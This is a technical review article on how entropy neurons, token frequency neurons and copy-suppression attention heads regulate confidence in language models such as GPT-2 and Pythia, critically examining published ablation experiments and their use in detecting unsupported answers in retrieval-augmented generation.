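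### Is calibration the neuron's function?

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that language models have dedicated circuitry for calibrating their confidence. This is a stronger claim than saying that the neuron reduces confidence. It means that training gave the neuron its weights because reducing confidence in the right places lowers the loss.

An entropy neuron's usefulness depends on when it activates, because any network can learn a constant temperature without one. Suppose a model gives its top prediction a probability of 0.95 in two equally common contexts, with only two possible tokens each time. It is right 99% of the time in the first context and 91% in the second. Overall it is right 95% of the time, so its average loss equals its entropy, and no single temperature would lower that loss. But if the model matched its confidence to its accuracy in each context, its average loss would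 fall from 0.199 to 0.179. An entropy neuron could help if it responded differently to the two contexts.

The reply to doubts about function is that training puts pressure on exactly this timing. If a slightly higher activation enlarges the divisor by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the average loss on the affected tokens changes by about

$$\varepsilon\,(H - \mathcal{L}),$$

where $H$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are now averages over those tokens. Training therefore tends to strengthen the neuron's activation in contexts where loss exceeds entropy, and to weaken it where entropy exceeds loss. Weight decay adds to the pressure, since it would shrink these neurons' long output vectors if they didn't reduce the loss.

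Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove part of this argument for predictions with two possible outcomes. If adjusting a trained model's probabilities with a simple, gradually varying function can't lower the loss by much, the model must be close to calibrated. For squared loss, the square of their measure of calibration error is at most the largest reduction in loss that such an adjustment could achieve. If the best adjustment would lower the loss by only 0.0001, for example, the calibration error can't exceed 0.01.

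Large networks are often calibrated, possibly because they can easily learn to adjust their confidence. A network that could lower its loss this way would probably have done so already. Entropy neurons fit this explanation well, since they give a transformer a simple way to rescale its logits without disturbing the rest of its computation.

The argument fails if the model can't represent the correction. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which the first class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve, so it is miscalibrated even at its lowest possible loss. The argument can also fail when a model fits a small training set too closely, as older image classifiers did, because a low training loss is weak evidence of a low loss on new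 data.

Even where the result holds, it applies to a whole model, not to individual neurons. A model can be well calibrated while one component makes it too cautious and another makes it too confident, and GPT-2 Small has entropy neurons with opposite effects on confidence. Training pressure makes it likely that neuron 11.2378 is useful in some contexts, but not necessarily the ones researchers have studied.

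#### Evidence from average loss

When Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated any of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, fixing its activation at its average, the loss rose. This is some direct evidence that the timing of these neurons' activity helps the model overall.

Together, the three neurons lower the loss by only about 0.0025 nats per token. Some of this benefit may come from the choice of replacement value in the ablation, since a neuron's average activation isn't necessarily the constant that raises the loss least. A fairer test would be to refit a single temperature after the ablation and check whether the loss is still higher than in the intact model.

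The result may not extend to larger models of the same family. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL had the opposite effect than in the smaller models. They call this an increase in confidence, but ablation also increased confidence in GPT-2 Medium, so they probably mean that entropy rose. If so, these neurons make GPT-2 XL more confident on average. They could still improve its calibration, but not by hedging.

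The most informative test of neuron 11.2378 would compare average loss with average entropy on the tokens where it fires strongly. If its function is to correct overconfidence, the two should be close when the neuron is intact, and clipping it should make the loss exceed the entropy. Stolfo and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Why repeated text is a natural place to hedge

Repetition makes a model very confident, and hedging reduces the loss most when a confident prediction is wrong. In ordinary text, copying what came earlier sometimes gives the wrong prediction, as in the "Mr. Smith" example, so this confidence is not always justified.

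GPT-2 Small also makes a simpler copying error, in which it predicts a word because the word appeared earlier. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and", where components in the earlier layers predict "love" again instead of "war". In a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the incorrect prediction after the second "Adobe" is a third "Adobe". Copying can therefore produce strong wrong predictions in this model, but these examples don't show how often, because McDougall and colleagues chose them from the cases where one attention head that suppresses copying had its largest effects. The examples also don't involve induction, which would predict "users" after the second "Adobe".

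Neuron 11.2378 becomes more active as a repetition continues, even though copying should become more reliable as the match gets longer. The need for a hedge depends on the difference between the model's confidence and its reliability, which could grow if confidence rises faster than reliability.

The same induction heads that make the model confident also activate a neuron that reduces its confidence. One conjecture is that the neuron corrects for evidence counted more than once, because several heads promote the same token. Suppose an earlier passage justifies odds of 10 to 1 for the copied token, and three heads responding to that passage each multiply the odds by 10. Their contributions to the logits add up, giving odds of 1,000 to 1. Dividing the logits by three would restore the odds to 10 to 1, so a larger divisor would be the right kind of correction.

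The experiments on repetition don't establish that hedging lowers the model's average loss. Copying never fails in the duplicated passages, so only the shorter repeats from C4 could show a benefit. To measure it, one would need to know how often the copied token was wrong when the neuron was active, and how much probability the model would have given that token with the neuron clipped. In the two-token case, if the model would otherwise be 99% confident, halving the logit gap lowers its average loss only when copying fails more than about once in 27 times.

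## Other components that lower confidence

Entropy neurons can lower a transformer's confidence by flattening the whole output distribution through the final normalisation. Other components can lower it by changing individual logits, either according to how common each token is or by reducing the score of one particular token.

### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives few clues about the next token, a model can reasonably give each token a probability equal to its share of all text. Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons that move the output towards or away from this distribution, and named them token frequency neurons. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M because its training text, the Pile, was public, so they could count its tokens.

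If $f_i$ is token $i$'s share of the training text and $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, the frequency direction is the vector with entries

$$v_i = \ln f_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ln f_j .$$

Common tokens have positive entries in $v$ and rare tokens have negative ones. Adding $v$ to equal logits reproduces the token frequencies of the training text exactly.

Suppose a text contains "the" 100 times, "cat" 10 times and "otter" once. The frequency direction is then $(2.30, 0, -2.30)$. The table shows how adding or subtracting a quarter of this vector changes the probabilities of "the", "cat" and "otter", in that order, in two contexts.

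| Original probabilities | Entropy | After adding | Entropy | After subtracting | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.65, 0.22, 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.13, 0.22, 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.89 | 0.40 |

The same change can therefore raise or lower confidence. For a small multiple $\alpha$ of the frequency direction, the entropy changes by

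$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(v, z),$$

where the covariance uses the model's own probabilities as weights. It is positive when the tokens with high logits tend to be common ones. Subtracting the direction then raises the entropy, as in the first row.

Stolfo and colleagues measured the distance between the training frequencies and the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

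$$D = \sum_i f_i \ln\frac{f_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero when the two distributions match. Over 10,000 tokens, higher entropy in Pythia 410M went with a smaller distance. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a very confident prediction leaves almost no probability for most common tokens. But high entropy alone doesn't make the distance small. A uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy and is still far from the frequencies of real text.

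#### Holding the frequency direction fixed

To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues adapted their test for entropy neurons. They mean-ablated a neuron, which changed the logits from $l$ to $l^{-i}$, and then restored the component along the frequency direction:

$$\tilde{l}^{-i} = l^{-i} + \frac{l\cdot v - l^{-i}\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v .$$

The change in loss that remains after this correction is the direct effect. As before, $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates how much of the total effect depends on the route under test, which here is the frequency direction.

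In the three-word example, suppose removing a neuron changes the logits by $(-1, 0, 1)$. This change is parallel to $v$, so the correction cancels it and the estimate is 100%. If removing another neuron lowers only the logit of "cat", the change is perpendicular to $v$, so the correction does nothing and the estimate is 0%.

The test doesn't completely separate the two kinds of neuron, because an entropy neuron that shrinks every logit also shrinks the logits' component along $v$. Some of its effect can therefore appear to depend on token frequency.

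In Pythia 410M, the test identified a group of last-layer neurons with a substantial effect through the frequency direction. Ablating them changed the distance from the training frequencies about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. Results were similar in Pythia 1B, where about 60% of the effect of the token frequency neurons depended on the frequency direction.

GPT-2 Small has neurons with a similar percentage, but its entropy neurons change the distance much more than these do. Token frequency neurons may therefore matter less in this model. The comparison is a little uneven, however, because OpenAI has not released GPT-2's training text, so Stolfo and colleagues estimated the frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of it.

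### Why neuron 23.417 suppresses common tokens

Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M lowers confidence on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues found that, on tokens the model had predicted correctly, the neuron raised the entropy of the output, brought the output closer to the token frequencies in the training data, and slightly increased the loss.

One would expect such a neuron to promote common tokens. Instead, its output vector points partly against the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Subtracting a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of $v$ changes the distance by

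$$\Delta D \approx -\varepsilon\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i - \sum_i f_i v_i\Big).$$

The distance shrinks only if the model gives common tokens more probability than their share of the training text. In the toy text, "the" makes up 90% of the words. If the model gives it a probability of 97%, taking some probability away from "the" moves the output towards the overall frequencies.

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is biased on average towards common tokens, beyond what their frequency justifies. The sign of the neuron's output does not fully support this conclusion, because it implies such a bias only where the neuron is active, and correct predictions may often be common words to which the model has given a high probability. Training could also remove a constant bias without a neuron, by adjusting the fixed offset that the final LayerNorm adds to each logit. The neuron would be more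 useful if the bias varied with context.

Weight decay could contribute to the bias. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Pinto and colleagues that weight decay affects rare tokens disproportionately, which the average loss doesn't reveal. Whether this explains the behaviour of neuron 23.417 is unknown.

A small group of neurons seems to be especially important for rare tokens. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) mean-ablated last-layer neurons in several Pythia and GPT-2 models. About 1% of the neurons affected the loss on rare tokens more than the trend among the others would predict, and no such group appeared for common tokens.

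Some of these neurons may be token frequency neurons, but entropy neurons could also be among them. Rare tokens often have a high loss, and a change in temperature has its largest effect on high-loss tokens. Liu and colleagues averaged the absolute changes in loss and did not measure the frequency direction separately, so their results can't distinguish the two types.

#### The effect reverses when text repeats

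Stolfo and colleagues also ran Pythia 410M on 100 passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, and tracked six token frequency neurons. Four of them (417, 3412, 2017 and 87) became much more active in the second copy. Clipping 417, 3412 or 87 raised the entropy more than clipping randomly chosen neurons did. The extra activity of these three neurons therefore makes the model more confident when text repeats.

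Clipping neuron 417 slightly raised the loss on tokens where the loss was low, and lowered it by a larger amount on tokens where it was high. Entropy neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small shows the reverse pattern. But the two neurons are in different models, so the comparison doesn't show that they would counteract each other in the same model.

Stolfo and colleagues don't explain why 417 lowers confidence on ordinary text and raises it during repetition. The three-word example suggests a reason. Suppressing common tokens flattens the distribution when the top token is common and sharpens it when the top token is rare. In ordinary text, many of the tokens a model predicts correctly are common words like "of" and "the". In a repeated passage, it can also predict unusual names and technical terms, and suppressing common tokens then shifts probability toward them.

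One could test this by sorting the tokens in the second copy by how common they are. Clipping 417 should raise entropy where the copied token is rare and lower it where the token is common.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites work by Niu and colleagues in which induction heads copied rare tokens less well than common ones. If the explanation is right, the neuron may partly compensate for this weakness by promoting rare tokens during repetition.

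### Attention heads that suppress copied tokens

GPT-2 Small also has an attention head, L10H7, that lowers confidence in tokens the model is about to copy. According to McDougall and colleagues, earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence, and the head's output lowers that token's logit. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that without the head, the model continues "All's fair in love and" with "love".

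The head's weights support this description. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits fall most. For 96%, a prediction of the token matches that token more strongly than any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's output remained.

Copy suppression acts on particular tokens, whereas an entropy neuron rescales all the logits together. The table uses example logits of 4, 3 and 1 for "love", "war" and "peace", and compares halving all three with subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" alone.

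| Change | p(love) | p(war) | Entropy | Loss if "war" follows | Loss if "love" follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Halve all logits | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Subtract 2 from "love" | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 1.41 |

Both changes raise the entropy, but only copy suppression makes "war" the most likely next token. Compared with halving the logits, it also lowers the loss about four times as much if "war" follows, and raises it about four times as much if "love" does. In practice, L10H7 lowers the average loss, but it hurts the prediction of almost as many tokens as it helps. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers a related problem, which is that if heads like L10H7 suppress copying in general, they should also suppress a true statement that appears in the prompt.

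McDougall and colleagues found that most heads lower the entropy of the output and make the model more overconfident. Head L10H7 does the opposite, and its effect is the most prominent of any head. Their statement that removing it turns the model from overconfident to underconfident contradicts their own measurements and is probably a slip.

L10H7 is also active when text repeats. On repeated random tokens, it had the highest score of any head for suppressing the token that induction would predict. GPT-2 Small therefore has at least two components that limit its confidence during repetition, L10H7 and neuron 11.2378. Neither group of researchers ablated both, so how much each contributes is unknown.

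Copy suppression can also distort ablation experiments. If a researcher disables a head that copies, L10H7 has less to suppress, so the damage looks smaller than it would otherwise. In the task where GPT-2 Small has to supply "Mary" or "John", L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of this compensation.

#### Copying develops before suppression

McDougall and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why copy suppression heads form. The heads might reduce overconfidence in general, correct crude copying by earlier layers, or offset a side effect of GPT-2's design. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits, which tends to make each token predict itself. This side effect can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

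They proposed testing the second reason by checking when the suppressing heads appear during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B on similar sentences about Mary and John at successive points in training. The correct answer is "Mary", but early on the models ranked "John", the repeated name, higher. At step 2,000, the 160M model ranked the correct name higher in only 32% of cases, even though its loss on ordinary text was still falling.

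A group of heads was already copying the repeated name at this stage. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their average on prompts without a repeated name, all three models shifted towards the correct answer. Suppression came later. L8H9, the most important suppressing head in the fully trained 160M model, placed less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000.

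Dahiya and Blondin then copied the suppressing head's final weights into the early version of each model. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69% in the 160M model and reached 89% and 81% in the two larger models. The early models therefore lacked a working suppressor, although adding the head alone did not make them match the final models' performance.

This order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, but it doesn't rule out a general role in reducing overconfidence, because Dahiya and Blondin compared the scores of the two names and did not measure entropy or calibration. L8H9 may also work differently from L10H7. In the same kind of sentence, L8H9 lowers the score of the wrong name, while L10H7 lowers the score of the correct one after other heads have promoted it.

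In the small models that *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) examines, a suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head rather than after it, so it can't respond to the copying head's output. It seems to slightly adjust the copying head's contribution instead of correcting an error after it occurs.

### Corrections before the last layer

Calibration can also change over several layers. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice exam questions to Phi-2, a 32-layer model. They applied the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would have answered at that point.

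Accuracy levelled off around layer 26, but calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell over the remaining layers. Joshi and colleagues found similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Last-layer neurons can't account for an improvement that begins before the last layer. However, the intermediate answers are only estimates, because the model doesn't normally convert these earlier states into an output.

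Joshi and colleagues also removed the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding matrix's singular values. Accuracy hardly changed and calibration error fluctuated slightly. They interpret this as evidence that the null space plays a limited role. But the intervention leaves the output of entropy neurons in the residual stream, where it still enlarges LayerNorm's divisor, so a small effect is expected if these neurons act through LayerNorm.

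Joshi and colleagues calculated a more informative direction by averaging the changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to the residual stream, each scaled to the same length. Adding a small amount of it reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy, including on a different set of questions. The direction is not concentrated in the null space, so entropy neurons are unlikely to be its main source. It did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2, and Joshi and colleagues did not identify which heads or neurons produce it.

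## Whether entropy neurons hold back copying from the prompt

If a prompt contains a false statement, a model can copy it or answer from what it learned in training. Tighidet and colleagues disabled entropy neurons to test whether they affect this, and concluded that the neurons suppress copying. However, disabling them changed at most 1% of answers, and not always towards copying.

### A false statement and a repeated opening

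Each prompt consists of a statement followed by a repeat of its opening, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer counts as copied if the model continues with "Italy", as remembered if it continues with "France", and as neither if it continues with anything else.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues built the prompts for an earlier paper, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024). They started from 5,313 questions based on ParaRel, a collection of simple facts, and removed those whose subject gives away the answer, such as the location of Princeton University Press. This left about 3,600 questions. They recorded each model's own answer to each question, then wrote three statements contradicting it, using the answers of the same kind to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This gave roughly 10,000 prompts per model.

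A remembered answer is therefore the one the model gave before, whether or not it is true. After reading that Harney County has its capital city in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns". This is correct, but it counts as neither copied nor remembered, because the prompt said "Taiwan" and the model had earlier answered "Oregon".

Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the answers involved no random sampling. In each model, they fixed all the selected entropy neurons (between 6 and 14) at their average activations and counted how many answers changed category. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of the same number of other neurons.

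They calculated the averages from these same prompts, all of which repeat their opening. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference data. If repetition raises a neuron's activation by a similar amount in every prompt, the ablated neuron keeps that extra activation. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by clipping neurons to their average level from before the text repeated. The copying experiment may therefore understate what entropy neurons do in response to repetition.

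### How many answers changed

The table shows the results, with the average for the random sets in brackets. The rank is the percentage of random sets that changed fewer answers than the entropy neurons did.

| Model | All answers that changed category | Rank | Neither to copied | Remembered to copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
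| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

With about 10,000 prompts, 0.1 to 1.0% is only 10 to 100 answers. The ranks are high for GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, but a random set of neurons would do as well as Mistral's entropy neurons about one time in eleven. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons consistently rank in the top 1% across models, although they list the lower ranks for Mistral and Pythia as a limitation.

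The 6.2% for Llama-3-8B probably represents very few answers, although it looks like the strongest result. Of the answers that were originally neither copied nor remembered, 6.2% became copied, 3.1% became remembered and 90.6% stayed the same. These figures match 2, 1 and 29 answers out of 32, or a multiple of those numbers. The group can't have been large, because over 9% of it changed while only 0.5% of all answers did. That limits it to about 2% of the total, so no more than about 14 answers moved from neither to copied.

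When the entropy neurons were disabled, 0.4% of Llama-3-8B's copied answers became remembered ones, compared with 0.0% for the random sets. Most answers were copied, so this is probably 20 to 40 answers. Disabling the entropy neurons may have made Llama-3-8B copy slightly less often overall, but this estimate relies on rounded percentages, and the exact counts would show whether it is right.

The evidence from Phi-1.5 is better. By the same reasoning, about a sixth of its answers were neither, so 2.5% is around 40 answers, compared with about 5 for an average random set. But 0.5% of its copied answers changed to something else, compared with 0.2% for the random sets, which offset much of the increase in copying.

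Answers changing from remembered to copied would show most directly that entropy neurons make a model rely on its knowledge over its prompt. Phi-1.5's answer for the official language of Kentucky changed in this way, from "English" to the prompt's "Japanese". Such changes were rare, however, and in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3-8B they were less common than with random neurons. Mistral is the clearest exception, at 2.2% against 0.6% with random neurons, but none of its "neither" answers became copied. Neither type of change to a copied answer exceeded the random average in all five models.

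### How the replacement value affects the results

Tighidet and colleagues repeated the experiment with other replacement values. The median and mode (most common value) are ordinary activations, like the mean. The low and high values are three standard deviations below and above the mean, or the lowest and highest observed activations if those are closer to the mean. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed category, with the rank in brackets.

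| Model | Mean | Median | Mode | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3 (98) | 0.2 (99) | 93.8 (100) | 0.5 (100) | 7.8 (99) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 (92.5) | 0.1 (74.5) | 0.1 (68.5) | 0.1 (96.5) | 1.5 (100) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 (99) | 1.1 (99) | 1.3 (98) | 1.2 (99) | 1.0 (95) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 (91) | 0.5 (92) | 0.5 (87) | 11.1 (99) | 2.3 (84) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 (99) | 0.1 (84) | 0.1 (60.5) | 0.9 (87) | 99.5 (99) |

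Only Phi-1.5 gives similar results throughout. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the mean with the median or mode reduces the change to 0.1% and lowers the rank to 84 or 60.5. There is no strong reason to prefer the mean, so the high rank in the main experiment is weak evidence about this model. Li and Subramani re-ran their main experiments with a second kind of ablation to check whether their results depended on this sort of choice.

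Setting all ten of Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to their high values changed 99.5% of its answers. Entropy neurons may have enormous influence over copying, or the intervention may have broken the model. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which studies image classifiers, warns that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably damage performance drastically. Li and Janson add that a replacement value can conflict with information from the rest of the model, creating a combination that never occurred in training. Llama-3-8B's ten entropy neurons may never all reach their high values at once, even if each sometimes does.

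Judging by the numbers, the model seems to have broken. If it had produced unrelated text for every prompt, all the copied and remembered answers would have moved to the "neither" category. Only the few answers already there would have stayed in their category, so the total that changed would be just under 100%.

If raising the neurons' activations had only suppressed copying, the remembered answers should have stayed the same. There were at least 180 remembered answers, because with fewer, a single switch to copying would have been more than the reported 0.5% of them. But only about 50 of all 10,000 answers kept their category, so most of the remembered answers must have changed. The simplest way to check would be to look at the new answers, but Tighidet and colleagues don't report them.

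The 93.8% for GPT-2 is harder to explain, because the mode is by definition a common value for each neuron. The six modes might rarely occur together, or the method of estimating the mode might have picked an unusual value. A breakdown would also fit this figure, because at most about 10% of GPT-2's answers were neither to begin with.

### Why greedy answers change at all

Entropy neurons are thought to rescale all the logits together. Rescaling alone can't change the answer under greedy decoding, so any change in that answer must come from another effect of the neurons.

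To see what this could be, compare two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be their rows in the unembedding matrix, with the learned scale absorbed, and let $x$ be the final residual stream before ablation. In a model with RMSNorm, the difference between their logits after ablation is

$$z_a - z_b = \frac{(u_a-u_b)\cdot x + \sum_i(\bar n_i-n_i)\,(u_a-u_b)\cdot w_i}{r'},$$

where the sum is over the ablated neurons and $r'$ is the new divisor. The divisor is always positive, so it can make the difference larger or smaller but can't reverse its sign.

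Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both use RMSNorm without an added offset. Rounding errors aside, every changed answer in these two models must therefore come from the sum in the numerator, which is the neurons' direct effect on the logits. This is true whatever the neurons' effect on entropy, so these changed answers are not evidence that confidence regulation affects copying.

#### Near-ties and joint effects

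A small direct effect is enough to change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. Small effects can also add up across neurons. If ten neurons each shift the difference between two logits by 0.02 in the same direction, the total shift is 0.2. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.06. Either total could reverse a lead of 0.05, but not a lead of 3. An answer can contain up to ten tokens, and a change in any of them could alter its category.

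Tighidet and colleagues don't report how close the leading tokens were, so the role of near-ties is an inference. The random sets offer some support for it. On average, they changed 0.3 to 0.7% of the "neither" answers but no more than 0.2% of the copied ones, as one would expect if copied answers usually have a large lead and "neither" answers a small one.

Copying is also the most common response to these prompts, so the copied answer is probably often the runner-up when a model gives some other answer. Even an arbitrary change to the logits would then turn some "neither" answers into copied ones. Entropy neurons do this more often than random neurons in four of the models, but that may be only because they change the logits more. A better control would use random sets of neurons whose direct effect on the logits is as large as that of the entropy neurons.

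The direct effect's share of the total effect doesn't predict how many answers change. Pythia-1.4B had the fewest changed answers, although Stolfo and colleagues found that most of the effect of entropy neurons in two other Pythia models is direct, meaning that it bypasses the normalisation. Pythia-1.4B's entropy neurons may be weak, or its leading tokens may be further apart.

#### An offset that favours common words

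GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5 use LayerNorm, which adds a fixed offset to each logit. LayerNorm's divisor scales the rest of the logit but not this offset, so a change in the divisor can change how tokens rank even if the neurons have no direct effect on the logits.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2's offset favours common words. They removed the offset and measured the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies of its training text. In GPT-2 Small, the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83, while in the two largest versions it rose only to 0.17.

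The offset gives entropy neurons a way to hold back copying. Suppose the context favours a rare copied name over a common word by 1.00, while the offset favours the common word by 1.05, so the common word scores 0.05 higher. If disabling the entropy neurons makes the divisor 10% smaller, the name's advantage from context rises to 1.11, and the name scores 0.06 higher.

GPT-2's results are consistent with this explanation. Copied answers replaced 3.3% of its "neither" answers, and almost none of its copied answers changed. But the explanation holds only if the original answers are more common words than the copied ones, and nobody has checked whether they are.

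A researcher could separate the two routes by repeating the ablation with the LayerNorm divisor frozen at its original value. If the same answers still changed, the cause would be the neurons' direct effect, whereas if they no longer changed, it would be the divisor acting together with the offset.

### Less confidence in copying, or less copying?

Stolfo and colleagues describe entropy neurons as a hedge that makes a model less confident when text repeats. Tighidet and colleagues say that the neurons inhibit copying, which is a considerably stronger claim because a model can become less confident in a copied answer and still give it. On a web page summarising the work, they call the neurons "essential components" for handling conflicts between a prompt and a model's knowledge. As support, they cite the 2.5% of "neither" answers that became copied answers in Phi-1.5.

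In some models, disabling these neurons changes slightly more answers than disabling random ones, but this experiment doesn't justify such a strong claim. The Phi-1.5 results are reasonable evidence of an effect on uncertain answers, but the direction of the changes differs between models.

The experiment is also a poor test of the hedging claim. An entropy neuron that only rescaled the logits could greatly reduce a model's confidence in "Italy" without changing any greedy answer. If the model sampled its tokens instead, the same neuron would make it say "Italy" less often whenever that was the top answer. Hedging does reduce copying in that sense, but it would equally reduce how often the model said "France" if that ranked first.

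This difference suggests a more direct test: measuring how the neurons change the gap between the logits of the copied and remembered answers. Hedging should shrink the gap whichever answer has the higher logit, whereas specifically inhibiting copying should always shift it towards the remembered answer, widening it when that answer already has the higher logit.

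## How entropy neurons affect uncertainty scores for answers based on documents

Many AI systems answer a question by searching a collection of documents and adding the passages they find to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This gives the model information it may not have learned in training, but the model can still make claims that the passages don't support, which researchers call hallucinations.

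One way to catch unsupported claims with little extra computation is to look at the entropy of the output, since the model already computes the next-token distribution. If the passages don't determine the answer, the distribution should be flatter and its entropy higher. This can work well. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports that, in a set of 2,000 RAG answers, 94% of those with low entropy were grounded in the documents, while 72% of those with high entropy were hallucinated.

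Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTRYGUE* that entropy neurons make entropy a less reliable measure of uncertainty. A model that answers correctly from a passage often copies words from it, and the induction heads that do the copying also activate entropy neurons. These neurons then raise the entropy of the correct answer, which can cause it to be wrongly flagged as uncertain. The documents here usually contain the right answer, unlike the prompts that contradict a model's stored knowledge, so copying is what the user wants.

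Studies of such warning scores usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. Suppose two unsupported answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported ones score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The unsupported answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

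### Measuring whether induction heads are idle

An induction head that finds no match often keeps most of its attention on one uninformative token, an attention sink. Bazarova and colleagues found that the sink can be a line break or a punctuation mark as well as the first token. Their measure of inactivity, SinkRate, is the largest average attention that any single position receives from the tokens of the answer:

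$$\mathrm{SinkRate} = \max_j \frac{1}{w_j}\sum_{i \in R} \alpha_{i,j}.$$

Here $R$ is the set of positions in the answer, $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $w_j$ is the number of answer positions that can attend to $j$.

A head that copies a four-token phrase moves its attention forward by one token at each step. If it always puts 0.9 of its attention on the token it is copying, each of the four source tokens receives an average of 0.225 over the four steps, so the SinkRate is 0.225. If the head instead puts 0.9 on the same line break at every step, the SinkRate is 0.9.

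Bazarova and colleagues averaged the SinkRate over the five heads with the highest induction scores. Hallucinated answers had higher averages in all four combinations of model and dataset they tested, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74. Idle induction heads are therefore a moderately good sign of an unsupported answer.

The measure has a weakness when answers are very short. If the answer is a single token, a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the right source token has the same SinkRate as one that puts 0.9 on a line break. This matters for CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, where the median answer is two to five words long, depending on the model.

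It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from induction in particular. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a classifier on sinks from every head in a model, and it beat other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 comparisons. They stress that the link between sinks and hallucination is a correlation. If idle heads of any kind predict hallucination, five random heads might predict it nearly as well as five induction heads, but Bazarova and colleagues used random heads as a control only in their ablations.

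### From copying to higher entropy

Bazarova and colleagues tested what induction heads contribute by replacing the outputs of the top five with their averages. They used correct CoQA answers from the third of answers with the lowest SinkRates. Loss and entropy rose sharply in all three models tested, and much more than when they replaced the outputs of five random heads in the same way. The induction heads therefore help the model find the answer and make the model more confident.

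The contrast with random heads is partly due to how the answers were selected, because these are the ones for which the induction heads were most active. However, ablating only five heads may understate the role of copying. In an experiment with repeated random tokens, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five identified induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's improvement from copying. A larger group of heads, most of which had almost no effect individually, accounted for nearly all of it.

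The same ablation tests whether the heads activate entropy neurons, as Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Bazarova and colleagues selected the last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most of the top 15 were more active when the SinkRate was low. In three models, ablating the five induction heads consistently reduced the neurons' overall activation, but ablating random heads did not.

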